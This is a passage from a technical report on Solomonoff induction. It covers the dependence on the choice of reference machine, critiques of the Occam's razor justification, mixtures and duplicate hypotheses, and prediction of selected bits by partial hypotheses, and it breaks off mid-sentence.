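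Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for the next one. Which description counts as simpler depends on the programming language. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s followed by 1s. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, and a mixture based on such a machine can predict a 1 after ten 0s. Neth concludes that the theory gives no reason to prefer the ordinary prediction unless there is an independent reason to prefer the ordinary machine.

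The usual reply is that the disagreement disappears with enough data. If the source is computable, every universal mixture converges to the true probabilities with probability 1, so any two of them converge to each other. Neth grants this for the sake of argument but points out that it doesn't help in the short run, since no finite number of green emeralds settles what to predict next. (Neth's main argument is that computable approximations lose even the long-run agreement.)

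The agreement does not extend to every sequence. In the 2018 work, Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another one, and an infinite sequence, such that the predictions of the two mixtures never converge on that sequence. This corrects a remark in the 2016 paper that any two such mixtures are asymptotically equivalent. The result is consistent with the invariance theorem, which keeps the total log losses of the two mixtures within a constant of each other, because the gap between the totals can swing back and forth forever inside that limit. The proof builds on a construction by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik of a sequence that passes every effective test of randomness but on which some universal mixture fails to converge. Under any given computable source, sequences on which two mixtures disagree forever have probability zero. They therefore don't matter in practice to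 someone who assumes a computable source, but they refute the claim that the choice of machine never matters in the long run.

### The argument for Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Simple hypotheses are easier to use, so the razor needs no theorem to justify it as a working habit. The claim that simpler hypotheses are also more likely to lead to the truth is disputed. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Hutter writes that simple explanations have a higher chance of leading to correct predictions, and describes science as the application of the razor. Rathmanner and Hutter see their derivation of $M$ from indifference between programs as a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

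Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument in two steps:

1. Solomonoff's predictors have a bias towards simplicity, in the sense that they favour continuations with short programs.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable: their predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the source is computable.

The conclusion is that predictors biased towards simplicity are reliable. This looks like a discovery, since we built in a preference for simplicity and derived success at prediction.

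Sterkenburg's objection relies on the theorem that the functions $M$ and the functions $\xi$ form the same class. Step 1 can then be restated, without mentioning program length, as the claim that Solomonoff's predictors are the mixtures that give a positive weight to every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Step 2 becomes the claim that these mixtures are reliable if the source is one of the hypotheses they give weight to. Together, the steps show that predictors which assume a computable source do well when the source is computable. Sterkenburg concludes that this result just returns the assumption built into the predictors. Any Bayesian mixture has the same property, since a mixture over any list of hypotheses, with any positive weights, converges to the truth if the truth is on the list.

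Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter puts the point in terms of dominance, which is all that the proof of convergence requires. The proof does not depend on how we chose the weights. For instance, if we reverse the order of the weights of the million simplest hypotheses on some machine, the simplest gets the weight of the millionth, and Occam's razor is reversed over those hypotheses. The result is still a universal mixture, and its predictions still converge. The simplest hypothesis now has a weight of at most one in a million, so the bound on errors when it is true rises to at least 14, which is a modest increase for such a large change in the weights.

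The choice of weights does affect the size of the error bound, and weights of $2^{-K}$ make it smallest for the simplest sources. But any weighting gives small bounds to the hypotheses it favours. The weights $2^{-K}$ are a good choice if simple sources are common, which the theorem doesn't establish. Rathmanner and Hutter offer some empirical evidence. Image compressors that look for repeated structure at different scales work particularly well on natural scenery, and a study that used Google to count integers on web pages found that those with low Kolmogorov complexity occur more often. Such evidence can support a bias towards simplicity in practice, but it can't justify induction from scratch, because using past regularities as a guide to future ones is already induction.

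Sterkenburg's 2016 paper ends with the more hopeful suggestion of treating computability as a limit on the forecaster. If people can only ever use computable methods, then a universal mixture predicts about as well as any method they could use, whatever nature is like. But the mixture isn't computable, so on the same assumption people couldn't use it.

Some machine-learning researchers still hope for a justification. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers the objections of Sterkenburg and Neth and concludes that the last philosophical word on the connection "has not yet been written". Its experiments show that randomly chosen network parameters tend to produce functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg accepts that this finding may be important for explaining why networks generalise. But it concerns one kind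 of simplicity, tied to one kind of compressor, and Sterkenburg sees little use in presenting this kind as a stand-in for a universal one.

### The search for a natural machine

If one machine were the natural choice, $K$ would be a definite number, and choosing a gruesome machine would be a mistake. Müller tried to find a criterion for which machines are natural. In the million-coin-toss example, the strange machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the strange one. This suggests that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate.

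Müller defines a random walk over all universal machines. After reading one bit, a machine processes the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If both a 0 and a 1 lead to universal machines, the walk takes each with probability 1/2. If only one of them does, the walk goes there. If the walk settled into fixed long-run frequencies, these would serve as probabilities for the machines. We could then average $M$ over all machines with these weights and get a probability for every string that depends on no arbitrary choice.

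Müller proves that no such long-run frequencies exist. The proof uses an infinite chain of universal machines, where each machine imitates the next with a probability that approaches 1 so quickly along the chain that the walk may never leave it. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus that produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Müller also gives a more general argument. Renaming a universal machine's outputs by a computable rule, such as swapping two particular strings, produces another universal machine. If every machine's outputs are renamed in the same way, the machines imitate one another exactly as before, so a criterion based on imitation must give each machine and its renamed version equal probability. There are infinitely many ways to rename the outputs, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities can't add up to one. Some restricted sets of machines do have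 well-defined long-run frequencies, but renaming turns each such set into another that is just as good. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason. The theorem itself covers only the random walk, so the wider conclusion rests on an argument about the information available to any other criterion.

Hutter had earlier proposed a less ambitious criterion, allowing only machines that a given reference machine can imitate with a short program. One could also demand the reverse, that the new machine can imitate the reference machine with a short program. The first demand would exclude the machine that favours $s$, and the second would exclude the machine $V$ with its 10,000 bits of overhead. But as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out, this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The same paper shows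 that a bad choice of machine can ruin AIXI's performance. There may still be good reasons from outside the theory to choose a particular machine, but Sterkenburg suspects that they would look much like arguments for particular assumptions about the data, which a universal method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Solomonoff came to a similar view. He wrote in 2009 that for quite some time he had seen the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and had looked for an objective replacement for the arbitrary choice. In his later work he accepted the choice as a necessary and subjective part of the theory that lets a forecaster include prior information. A meteorologist, for instance, could start from a machine with the equations of fluid motion built in, which would shorten every hypothesis that uses them. $K$ then counts only the bits needed to specify what the machine does not already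 contain.

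## Whether hypotheses are separate objects: mixtures, duplicates and continuous families

So far this report has treated hypotheses as a list of rival theories, each with its own share of belief. This works well for the two biased coins but much less well for the full class of lower semicomputable semimeasures. The problem already appears in the oldest formula for learning about a coin.

### Laplace's rule and the urn

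Suppose that a coin lands 1 with an unknown probability $\theta$, and that all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. For a given $\theta$, a particular string of $n$ bits with $k$ ones has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. The average over all $\theta$ is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

The probability that the next bit is 1 is the value for the string with a 1 added, divided by the value for the string itself. For a string of $n$ bits containing $k$ ones, this equals $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which Laplace derived in the eighteenth century when considering the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After 110, the probability of another 1 is 3/5.

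Suppose an urn holds two balls, one marked 0 and one marked 1. We draw a ball at random, record its mark, and put it back with a new ball of the same mark. After $n$ draws with $k$ ones, the urn holds $n+2$ balls, of which $k+1$ are marked 1, so the next draw is a 1 with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$, as in Laplace's rule. The urn gives the sequence 110 probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, and the integral gives the same value, $2!\,1!/4!=\tfrac1{12}$.

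Someone who knows how the urn works is uncertain only about the draws, while someone tossing the coin is also uncertain which of infinitely many laws produces the data. Both make the same predictions after every history, so one predictor describes them both. The urn scheme, known as Pólya's urn, began as a model of contagion, in which each case actually makes another more likely. Bayesian statisticians use it to describe a learner's changing information. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) mentions both uses.

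No amount of data could tell the two apart. The urn's probability for a string depends on how many 1s the string contains, not on their order, and Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite sequence with this property behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn at random. As *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains, the limiting fraction of balls marked 1 in the urn corresponds to the bias. Conversely, according to *Characterization of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (2023), tosses of a coin follow an urn's rule whenever the bias has a Beta distribution, a family that includes the uniform distribution.

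### A class that contains its own averages

A class containing only coins with a fixed bias excludes the urn, because the urn's probability for a 1 changes with the history. Solomonoff's class includes the urn as a hypothesis with its own weight, because the urn's measure is computable. Any mixture of hypotheses with lower semicomputable weights, including $\xi$ itself, is also in the class and has its own weight. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) calls this very convenient and notes that most classes do not contain their own mixtures.

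If the mixture $\xi$ is one of the hypotheses in its own sum, no data can raise or lower its weight. After data $x$, a hypothesis $\nu$ with starting weight $w$ has weight $w\,\nu(x)/\xi(x)$, which is just $w$ when $\nu$ is $\xi$. Deleting $\xi$ from the list and dividing the other weights by $1-w$ would not change any prediction.

The two coins show what this does to the weights of more ordinary theories. Coin A lands 1 with probability 3/4 and coin B with probability 1/4, and $\rho$ is their equal mixture. If $\rho$ may appear on the list next to A and B, we can write the same predictor in many ways:

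| Way of writing $\rho$ | Weight of A at the start | Weight of A after 11 | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,A + 0.5\,B$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| $0.2\,A + 0.2\,B + 0.6\,\rho$ | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| $0.001\,A + 0.001\,B + 0.998\,\rho$ | 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.7 |

We could repair this by also counting the share of A inside $\rho$. In the middle row, that adds 0.6 × 0.9 to 0.36 and brings the total back to 0.9. But we would then have to say which hypotheses are basic and which are averages, and coin A is an average too. It behaves like "a 1, then coin A" with probability 3/4 and like "a 0, then coin A" with probability 1/4. Both are computable hypotheses, and we can split them again in the same way.

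Deterministic hypotheses are the only ones that can't be split into a mixture of others. A fair coin tossed three times, for instance, is an equal average of eight deterministic hypotheses, each predicting one sequence from 000 to 111. *Universal Learning Theory* explains that a sum over deterministic programs is as rich as one over all semimeasures because probabilistic hypotheses are averages of deterministic ones. Yet deterministic hypotheses don't make a satisfactory list of basic theories either. An endless run of fair tosses has uncountably many possible sequences, each with probability zero, and no program generates most of them.

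### Mixtures of mixtures

We can also move weight around in this way in universal mixtures. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives a simple example. If we scale a universal mixture down and add a multiple of any one hypothesis $\rho$, keeping the total weight at most one, we get another universal mixture, because this only rescales the old weights and raises the weight of $\rho$.

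Nathan Young's *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* extends this to sums over all universal mixtures at once. Multiplying out the weights shows that such a sum is itself a universal mixture. Conversely, every universal mixture $\xi$ can be written as such a sum, which is proved as follows.

1. Take any weighted sum $c$ of all the universal mixtures. Since $c$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, it already appears in the list for $\xi$, say with weight 0.002.
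2. Subtract $\delta = 0.001$ from the weight of $c$, and divide all the resulting weights by $1-\delta$. Every hypothesis still has a positive weight, so the new sum, $\xi'$, is a universal mixture.
3. Putting back what we subtracted gives
$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta\,c = 0.999\,\xi' + 0.001\,c.$$
4. Now write out $c$ as a sum over all the universal mixtures. This gives each of them a positive weight, and $\xi'$ gets at least 0.999.

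Any smaller positive $\delta$ also works, so the weight on the single member $\xi'$ can be as close to 1 as we like. $\xi'$ changes with $\delta$, and for small $\delta$ it is nearly the same predictor as $\xi$. The proof shows that $c$ and $\xi'$ are on the lists but not how to find them. Sterkenburg had earlier given a similar construction for a fixed list of all the semimeasures. It leaves each hypothesis a small fraction of its weight and combines the rest into one semimeasure, which is already on the list and can have a weight as close to 1 as we like. We can therefore describe the same universal mixture as spreading its weight over infinitely many hypotheses or as putting almost all of it on one.

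Young's purpose was to model learning from a dataset. Solomonoff's mixture predicts a single sequence, but a language model learns from many separate texts. One could join the texts end to end, but the joined sequence may contain information that the texts don't, such as the fact that someone sorted them. The hierarchical version instead assigns a weight $H(U)$ to each universal machine $U$. After it has seen the strings $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the weights are proportional to

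$$H(U)\,M_U(x_1)\,M_U(x_2)\cdots M_U(x_N),$$

where $M_U$ is Solomonoff's predictor on the machine $U$. The order of the strings makes no difference to this product. To predict a new string, the method averages the predictors $M_U$ with the new weights. If the strings come from a source with weight $2^{-100}$, the total log loss exceeds that of the source by less than 100 bits, so over 10,000 strings the average excess is below 0.01 bits per string. Young also notes that the reweighted average is again the $M$ of some universal machine. Training on a dataset therefore amounts to changing the reference machine to suit the data, although the starting weights $H$ are as arbitrary as the machine was before.

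With several strings, it does matter how we divide a mixture into hypotheses. Suppose the first string is 11. If one unknown coin, A or B, produces every string, A now has weight 0.9 and the next string begins with a 1 with probability 0.7. If someone picks a new coin for each string, that probability is still 0.5. The two descriptions are equivalent ways of writing $\rho$ for a single string, but they are different predictors for a pair of strings, and each of those predictors can also be written in many ways.

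Young calls the hierarchical version the ideal unbounded solution for machine learning over sets of sequences. The claim depends on the sequences being independent draws from one source, which is doubtful for texts that quote or answer one another. It also depends on a computable form of de Finetti's theorem for semimeasures, which Young expects to hold but does not prove.

### Duplicates

Young has another reservation, which applies to Solomonoff's original theory too. Both are "monolithic", in that they run every program separately, even if two programs always make the same predictions.

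No algorithm can remove all the duplicates, again because of the halting problem. A program that prints 0s while it simulates a Turing machine and switches to 1s if that machine halts duplicates "0s forever" if and only if the machine never halts. Duplicates are easier to avoid with a reflective oracle, a randomised device that answers questions about the output of programs that may consult the same device. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that such an oracle makes it possible to find, for any two measures that differ, a string to which they give different probabilities. One can then add up only measures known to be distinct, so each counts once.

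The *coding theorem* limits how much weight a theory can gain from having duplicate programs, provided the programs print a finished string and halt. As *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains, a string that many programs print must also have at least one short program. Suppose that $2^{20}$ programs of 50 bits each print the same string. Together they have weight $2^{-30}$. The total weights of all the strings sum to at most one and can be approximated from below, which is enough to build a machine that gives each string of weight $w$ a codeword of about $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. The string therefore has a program of about 30 bits, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the string. Counting all its programs gives it at most a constant factor more weight than counting only the shortest.

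*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports, from work by Péter Gács, that the theorem fails for the monotone machines of prediction theory, though a slightly weaker bound holds. According to Hutter, if the shortest program for the beginning of a sequence has length $\ell$, counting all the programs instead of only the shortest gains at most $2\log_2\ell$ bits plus a constant, or about 20 bits plus the constant for a 1,000-bit program. These results are about strings and don't carry over directly to hypotheses, since no algorithm can gather up all the programs for one hypothesis.

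Two formulations of a physical theory can be duplicates in this sense. For example, Newton's forces and the principle of least action give the same orbits for the planets. If we turn each formulation into a program for predicting the planets' positions, $M$ includes both. If the program based on least action is three bits longer, it gets an eighth of the other's weight, and this ratio never changes because both programs give every observation the same probability. In a list of semimeasures without repeats, the two are a single hypothesis, so the question of which formulation is true doesn't arise. A physicist may still prefer one because it is easier to extend to new phenomena, but the extended theory makes different predictions and is therefore a separate hypothesis with its own weight.

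### Continuous families

Near-duplicates are more common than exact ones. Distinguishing a coin with bias 0.7 from one with bias 0.7001 would take tens of millions of tosses, and there are infinitely many biases in between. Most of them are uncomputable, so the corresponding coins are not in Solomonoff's class. Their average can still be in the class, as Laplace's rule shows. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* uses this to address the concern about coins with uncomputable biases. Whether or not the source is computable, the expected log loss of $M$ exceeds that of any computable mixture, including one over a continuous family, by at most a constant that depends on the complexity of the mixture.

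Troiani and Murfet show in detail how a sum over programs can contain such an average. Let $w$ stand for the parameters of a statistical model, $\varphi(w)$ for their prior density, and $p(z\mid w)$ for the probability that the model gives to an observation $z$. The probability of $n$ observations, averaged over all parameters, is the *Bayesian evidence*

$$Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\,p(z_1\mid w)\cdots p(z_n\mid w)\,dw.$$

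For a coin with uniform prior, this is Laplace's $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. Troiani and Murfet use programs to approximate an integral, much as school calculus does by cutting an area into thin strips. Their sampler divides the parameter space into cells and chooses one at random according to the prior. It generates an observation using the parameters at the cell's centre, then divides that cell into smaller ones, chooses one of them, and repeats the process.

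In the worked example, the model has two parameters between 0 and 1, and a 1 has probability $(4+w_1+w_2)/16$. For the first observation the sampler uses the centre of the whole square, which gives 5/16. For the second it uses the centre of one of the four quadrants, and for the third the centre of a cell with 1/64 of the area. The fourth observation uses the same cell, because the cells only have to shrink fast enough to keep the error in the logarithm of the probability below $1/t^2$ at step $t$. These bounds sum to $\pi^2/6$ over all steps, so the sampler's probability for any data lies within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, or about 5.2, of the evidence $Z_n$, however long the data. One fixed program does this for all $n$, so it is a single hypothesis in the list, and $M$ dominates it.

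For data drawn independently from a fixed source, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes how the evidence behaves as $n$ grows. Combining the two results, Troiani and Murfet obtain a bound on the total log loss of $M$, in natural logarithms:

$$-\ln M(z_1\cdots z_n) \;\le\; n\,L_n(w_0) + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + C_n.$$

Here $nL_n(w_0)$ is the log loss of the best parameters $w_0$ on the same data. The last term, $C_n$, is bounded with high probability and includes the length of the sampler's program. The number $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, and its multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that makes a smaller correction.

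In a *regular* model, where each parameter has a separate effect on the predictions, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so it is 1/2 for a coin. We can check this with Laplace's rule, whose log loss when exactly half the tosses are 1s exceeds that of a fair coin by 3.0 bits after 100 tosses and by 6.3 bits after 10,000. A hundred times as much data adds about $\tfrac12\log_2 100$, or 3.3 bits. Intuitively, $n$ tosses determine a bias to an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt n$, which takes $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ binary digits to write down, and the mixture incurs about one bit of extra loss for each digit it learns.

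The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also has a geometric meaning. The total prior probability of the parameters whose expected loss per observation is within $t$ of the best shrinks roughly like $t^{\lambda}$ as $t$ shrinks. A small $\lambda$ therefore means that a comparatively large part of the space makes nearly optimal predictions. For example, suppose a fair coin is modelled as having bias $\tfrac12+\tfrac14ab$, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. The predictions are right whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so there are two lines of duplicates. The model has two parameters, but its learning coefficient is only 1/2, with multiplicity 2. Duplicates within a continuous family thus reduce the extra loss incurred while learning.

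The bound is an upper limit on the loss of $M$, and $M$ may do much better. In this example the fair coin is also a separate hypothesis with a short program, so the extra loss of $M$ relative to it stays below a constant instead of growing with $\log n$. One of the theorem's technical conditions is that the model never gives any observation a probability below some fixed positive number. The theorem still shows that one entry in the list can be a continuum of theories.

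### What a predictor says about belief in a theory

These results support an argument against reading the weights as degrees of belief:

1. A predictor is a function that assigns a probability to every finite string.
2. If the class of hypotheses contains averages of its members, one such function can be written as many different weighted sums.
3. These sums can give the same theory very different weights, as coin A's 0.9, 0.36 and 0.0018 after the bits 11 show.
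4. The degree of belief in a theory is its weight.
5. The predictor alone therefore doesn't settle how strongly to believe a theory.

One could avoid the conclusion by restricting the class of theories. If only coins with fixed biases count, Laplace's rule can be written as a mixture in only one way, because the weight of any range of biases must equal the probability that the long-run frequency of 1s falls in that range. But Solomonoff's class is meant to exclude as little as possible. One could also replace the fourth premise and measure belief in a theory by the largest weight it can have in any way of writing the predictor. For coin A in $\rho$ that maximum is 1/2, since $\rho$ gives a long run of 1s little more than half the probability that A gives it. The maximum is also 1/2 for B and 1 for $\rho$ itself, so the three add up to 2, but degrees of belief in rival theories shouldn't add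 up to more than 1. A third option is to declare one list of theories and one set of weights official. This makes the beliefs definite, but they then come from the chosen list and weights rather than from the predictor.

Defenders of the theory can accept the argument and reply that it makes little difference. All the ways of writing a predictor give the same predictions and, as Sterkenburg observes, the same dominance, so the guarantee of convergence is unaffected. Rathmanner and Hutter allow that the weights of individual hypotheses may reflect someone's psychology, but say that a rational decision should use the mixture. An older statistical tradition, going back to de Finetti, takes predictions as its starting point. *Sufficientness postulates for measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (2023) describes this tradition as focused on "observable quantities instead of unknown parameters" and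 reports renewed interest in it.

The reply is stronger than it may look, because belief in a theory can often be restated as belief in an observable event. For example, all three rows of the table give the same probability that most of the first 1,001 tosses are 1s. It is 1/2 at the start and almost exactly 0.9 after the bits 11, and these are the weights of A in the first row. If enough data would tell two theories apart, the predictor determines how likely the data are to favour each one.

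How much to believe each theory remains unsettled when no data could tell the theories apart, as with the urn and the coin of unknown bias. A forecaster can ignore this question. It matters more for Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that the weight $2^{-K}$ determines how much to believe a theory invented after seeing the evidence, because that weight belongs to one of many ways to write the predictor.

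## Hypotheses that predict only part of the data

In a sequence such as 11 00 00 11 00 11…, every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) note in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child will quickly learn the pattern and predict the even bits correctly. But the pattern gives no probabilities for the odd bits, so it is only a partial hypothesis, and Solomonoff's hypothesis class does not include it.

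If fair coin tosses supplied the odd bits, the source would be computable and the usual convergence theorem would apply. The problem is harder when the odd bits come from an uncomputable source, such as someone who chooses each one after seeing the predictor's forecasts, because then no hypothesis in the class is the true source.

Dominance alone doesn't settle this case. The class contains the hypothesis "fair coin tosses, each printed twice", which loses one bit on every odd bit and nothing on the even bits. The mixture's total loss can exceed this hypothesis's by at most $K$ bits, where $K$ is the hypothesis's complexity. But if the odd bits are partly predictable and the mixture loses 50 fewer bits on them than this hypothesis does, it can lose $50+K$ bits on the even bits without violating the bound.

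The same problem arises in *online classification*, where a learner repeatedly sees an input, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of character images, each followed by the code for that character. The rule from image to character may be fairly simple even if no simple law describes which images turn up. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine a classifier that separates colour films from black-and-white ones. The classifier should be easy to learn, but it isn't even clear what a realistic probability distribution over films would be.

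### Normalised and unnormalised predictions

Lattimore and colleagues define a rule as a computable function that reads the bits so far and outputs 0, 1 or "no prediction". They proved that if a rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all are correct, normalised $M$'s probability for the bits that the rule predicts converges to 1, whatever the other bits are. Unnormalised $M$ can fail to converge even on repeated bits. They found the difference surprising, because other predictive results in the field hold with or without normalisation.

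Unnormalised $M$ fails because some of its probability is missing. The following procedure shows how much can be missing. For a given number $n$, it starts with the empty string and approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the estimate for one of the string's two continuations rises above $2^{-n}$, it extends the string with the other bit. Each extension leaves behind a continuation with probability above $2^{-n}$, and the total probability is at most 1, so the string must stop growing at some $z$. Neither $z0$ nor $z1$ then has a probability above $2^{-n}$.

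Yet $z$ itself is fairly probable, because a short program can carry out this process and print $z$ as it goes. The program only needs to contain $n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. For $n=100$, $z$ has a probability of at least about $2^{-13}$, up to a constant factor, while its two continuations together have at most $2^{-99}$. So nearly all of $z$'s probability comes from programs that print $z$ and then print nothing more.

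Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence and then write every bit twice. A few extra instructions can turn a program that stops producing output after a bit of the original sequence into one that stops between the two copies of that bit. As a result, at least a fixed fraction of $M$'s probability is assigned to neither bit at infinitely many even positions, so $M$'s probability for the correct bit can't converge to 1. It stays above some positive constant, though, and normalisation rescales the probabilities of the two possible bits so that they sum to 1.

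The proof that normalised $M$ succeeds looks at the programs that break the rule:

1. A program that breaks the rule does so for the first time at a definite bit. Since the rule is computable, we can find that bit and cut off the output there, which turns the program into one that prints a single finished string.
2. Changing the last bit of a finished string changes its complexity by at most a constant. Programs for the finished string with the wrong last bit therefore have about as much total weight as programs for the one with the right last bit.
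3. Programs for finished strings have less and less weight compared with $M$ as the strings get longer. For example, $M$ gives every string of 0s at least a fixed probability, because of the program that prints 0s forever. The programs that print exactly $n$ zeros and halt have a total weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$, which tends to zero.
4. The wrong bit's share of the normalised prediction therefore tends to zero.

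Step 3 has to hold on every sequence, and for this Lattimore and colleagues cite an unpublished proof that four other mathematicians communicated privately in 2010. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, and say this is also why Lattimore and colleagues' paper gives no rate of convergence. They also point out that the negative result depends on how $M$ is defined. Lattimore and colleagues define $M$ by a universal machine, whereas Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow any member of the class that dominates all the others, and think unnormalised predictions fail for some of these members but not all.

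### How large the errors can be

On a fully computable sequence, the mixture's errors add up to at most about $K\ln 2$. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound holds for selected bits, with the complexity of the rule in place of $K$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that it doesn't. In their counterexample, each even bit repeats the bit before it, yet normalised $M$'s errors on the even bits add up to infinity. The total grows very slowly, but for infinitely many $N$ it is at least a constant times $\log N/\log\log N$ after $N$ bits.

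The proof turns prediction into a game. Alice has one unit of weight, which she places on strings in instalments. Her weight on a string represents the probability that the sequence begins with that string and then breaks the rule. Bob assigns probabilities to the strings themselves, and may raise them later but never lower them. Alice's weight on a string divided by Bob's probability for it is the chance that the sequence breaks the rule right after that string. Bob wants these chances to sum to at most 1 along every path.

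Suppose Alice starts with 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. To keep the sum at 1 or below, Bob must give the string 0 a probability of at least 1/2.

- If he gives it more than 1/2, then less than 1/2 remains for the string 1. Alice puts her other 1/2 on 1, and the chance of a violation there is above 1.
- If he gives it exactly 1/2, all of that must go to 00. Alice puts her other 1/2 on 01. Bob can now give 01 at most 1/2, so the sum along that path is at least $\tfrac14+1=\tfrac54$.

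Bob loses because he has to commit probability before he knows where he will need it. He would have won if he had known all of Alice's moves in advance. An approximation of $M$ from below is constrained in the same way. Bauwens and Kuznetsov build the infinite total by nesting larger and larger versions of this game.

The result applies to the old question of whether the sun will keep rising. As a run of 0s grows, the predictor's probability that the 0s will continue forever tends to 1. Suppose instead that the even bits record sunrises, with a 0 for each one, and the odd bits come from a black box with no known connection to the sun. For some outputs of the box, the predictor's probability of a sunrise tomorrow approaches 1, but the product of its sunrise probabilities over all future days, given the box's outputs, is zero. Such outputs are uncomputable and have probability zero under every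 computable measure, so this is more a limit on what we can prove than a practical worry.

The errors do shrink to zero. For every power $\gamma>1$, Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the errors raised to that power have a finite sum. (Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on behave in this way, since their sum is infinite but their squares add up to about 1.64.) This also gives a public proof that normalised $M$ converges on every computable rule. If a program of $k$ bits can check whether a string obeys the rule, their bound on the sum is proportional to

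$$k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}.$$

For squared errors, each extra bit in the rule roughly quadruples the bound, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a million. The paper leaves open whether a bound polynomial in $k$ holds.

A polynomial bound does hold for classifiers that run within a time limit. If a program of $k$ bits computes the label of every input within a fixed computable time bound, the predictor's errors on the labels, each raised to the power $\gamma$, add up to at most a constant times $k^{1+\gamma}\log^{2\gamma}k$. The constant depends on the time limit. For squared errors, the bound grows roughly as $k^3$, so doubling the program's length makes it about eight times as large.

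The time limit helps because it lets us list all the candidate classifiers, with a default answer for any that run too long. There are fewer than $2^k$ of them. Suppose we always predict the label that most of the remaining candidates give. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the candidates drop out, so this happens fewer than $k$ times. Even so, the unpowered errors can add up to infinity for the simplest classifier, which labels everything 0.

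These difficulties disappear if we specify in advance which bits the predictor has to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe a version of $M$ whose hypotheses give probabilities only for the labels and take the inputs as given. Only the labels then contribute to the log loss, and dominance bounds the total error by $k\ln 2$ plus a constant, however irregular the inputs are, where $k$ is the length of a program for the classifier. AIXI's hypotheses likewise take the agent's actions as given.

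The drawback of this version is that someone must divide the data into inputs and labels beforehand. Bauwens and Kuznetsov say that it can't handle cases where a person wants consistent probabilities for every bit, or cares about several kinds of catastrophe that depend on overlapping parts of the data.

### Completing a partial hypothesis with the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum gets a similar bound without dividing the data in advance. The idea is to turn the partial rule into a complete hypothesis that follows the rule where the rule makes a prediction and copies the mixture's own forecast everywhere else. Suppose the data are 110011 and the predictor and this comparison hypothesis give the following probabilities to the bits that actually come:

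| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Comparison hypothesis | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The odd bits contribute equally to both products and cancel. The comparison hypothesis gives the whole string $1/(0.7\times0.8\times0.9)$, or about 1.98, times as much probability as the predictor does, an advantage of 0.99 bits. This equals the predictor's log loss on the even bits. If the comparison hypothesis belongs to the class, dominance limits this advantage to $K$ bits on every sequence, where $K$ is the hypothesis's complexity. The predictor's total log loss on the even bits is then at most $K$ bits, and its errors on them add up to at most $K\ln2$.

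For the ordinary $M$, the comparison hypothesis is not always in the class, because $M$'s forecasts are only limit computable. If it were always in the class, the errors on repeated bits would always have a finite sum, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorem shows that the sum can be infinite.

Giving the programs access to a stronger computer doesn't help either. A device that solves the halting problem would make $M$'s forecasts computable, but programs that use the device form a larger class, and they can't compute the forecasts of the best predictor for that class. A reflective oracle, which programs can query about one another, avoids this problem. Programs with such an oracle can compute the forecasts of a predictor that dominates their class, so they can also compute any hypothesis that copies or amends those forecasts. Kusum proves that every such hypothesis belongs to the class.

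The method also covers rules that only narrow down a probability, such as Rathmanner and Hutter's coin that lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time. Kusum lets a model set computable lower and upper limits on the probability of a 1 after each history. These limits are 0 and 1 where the model makes no prediction. The comparison hypothesis then moves the predictor's forecast to the nearest permitted value. For this coin, it changes a forecast of 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves a forecast of 0.6 unchanged.

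Let $d_t$ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step $t$ to the permitted range, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program for the limits. If the true source respects the limits, then

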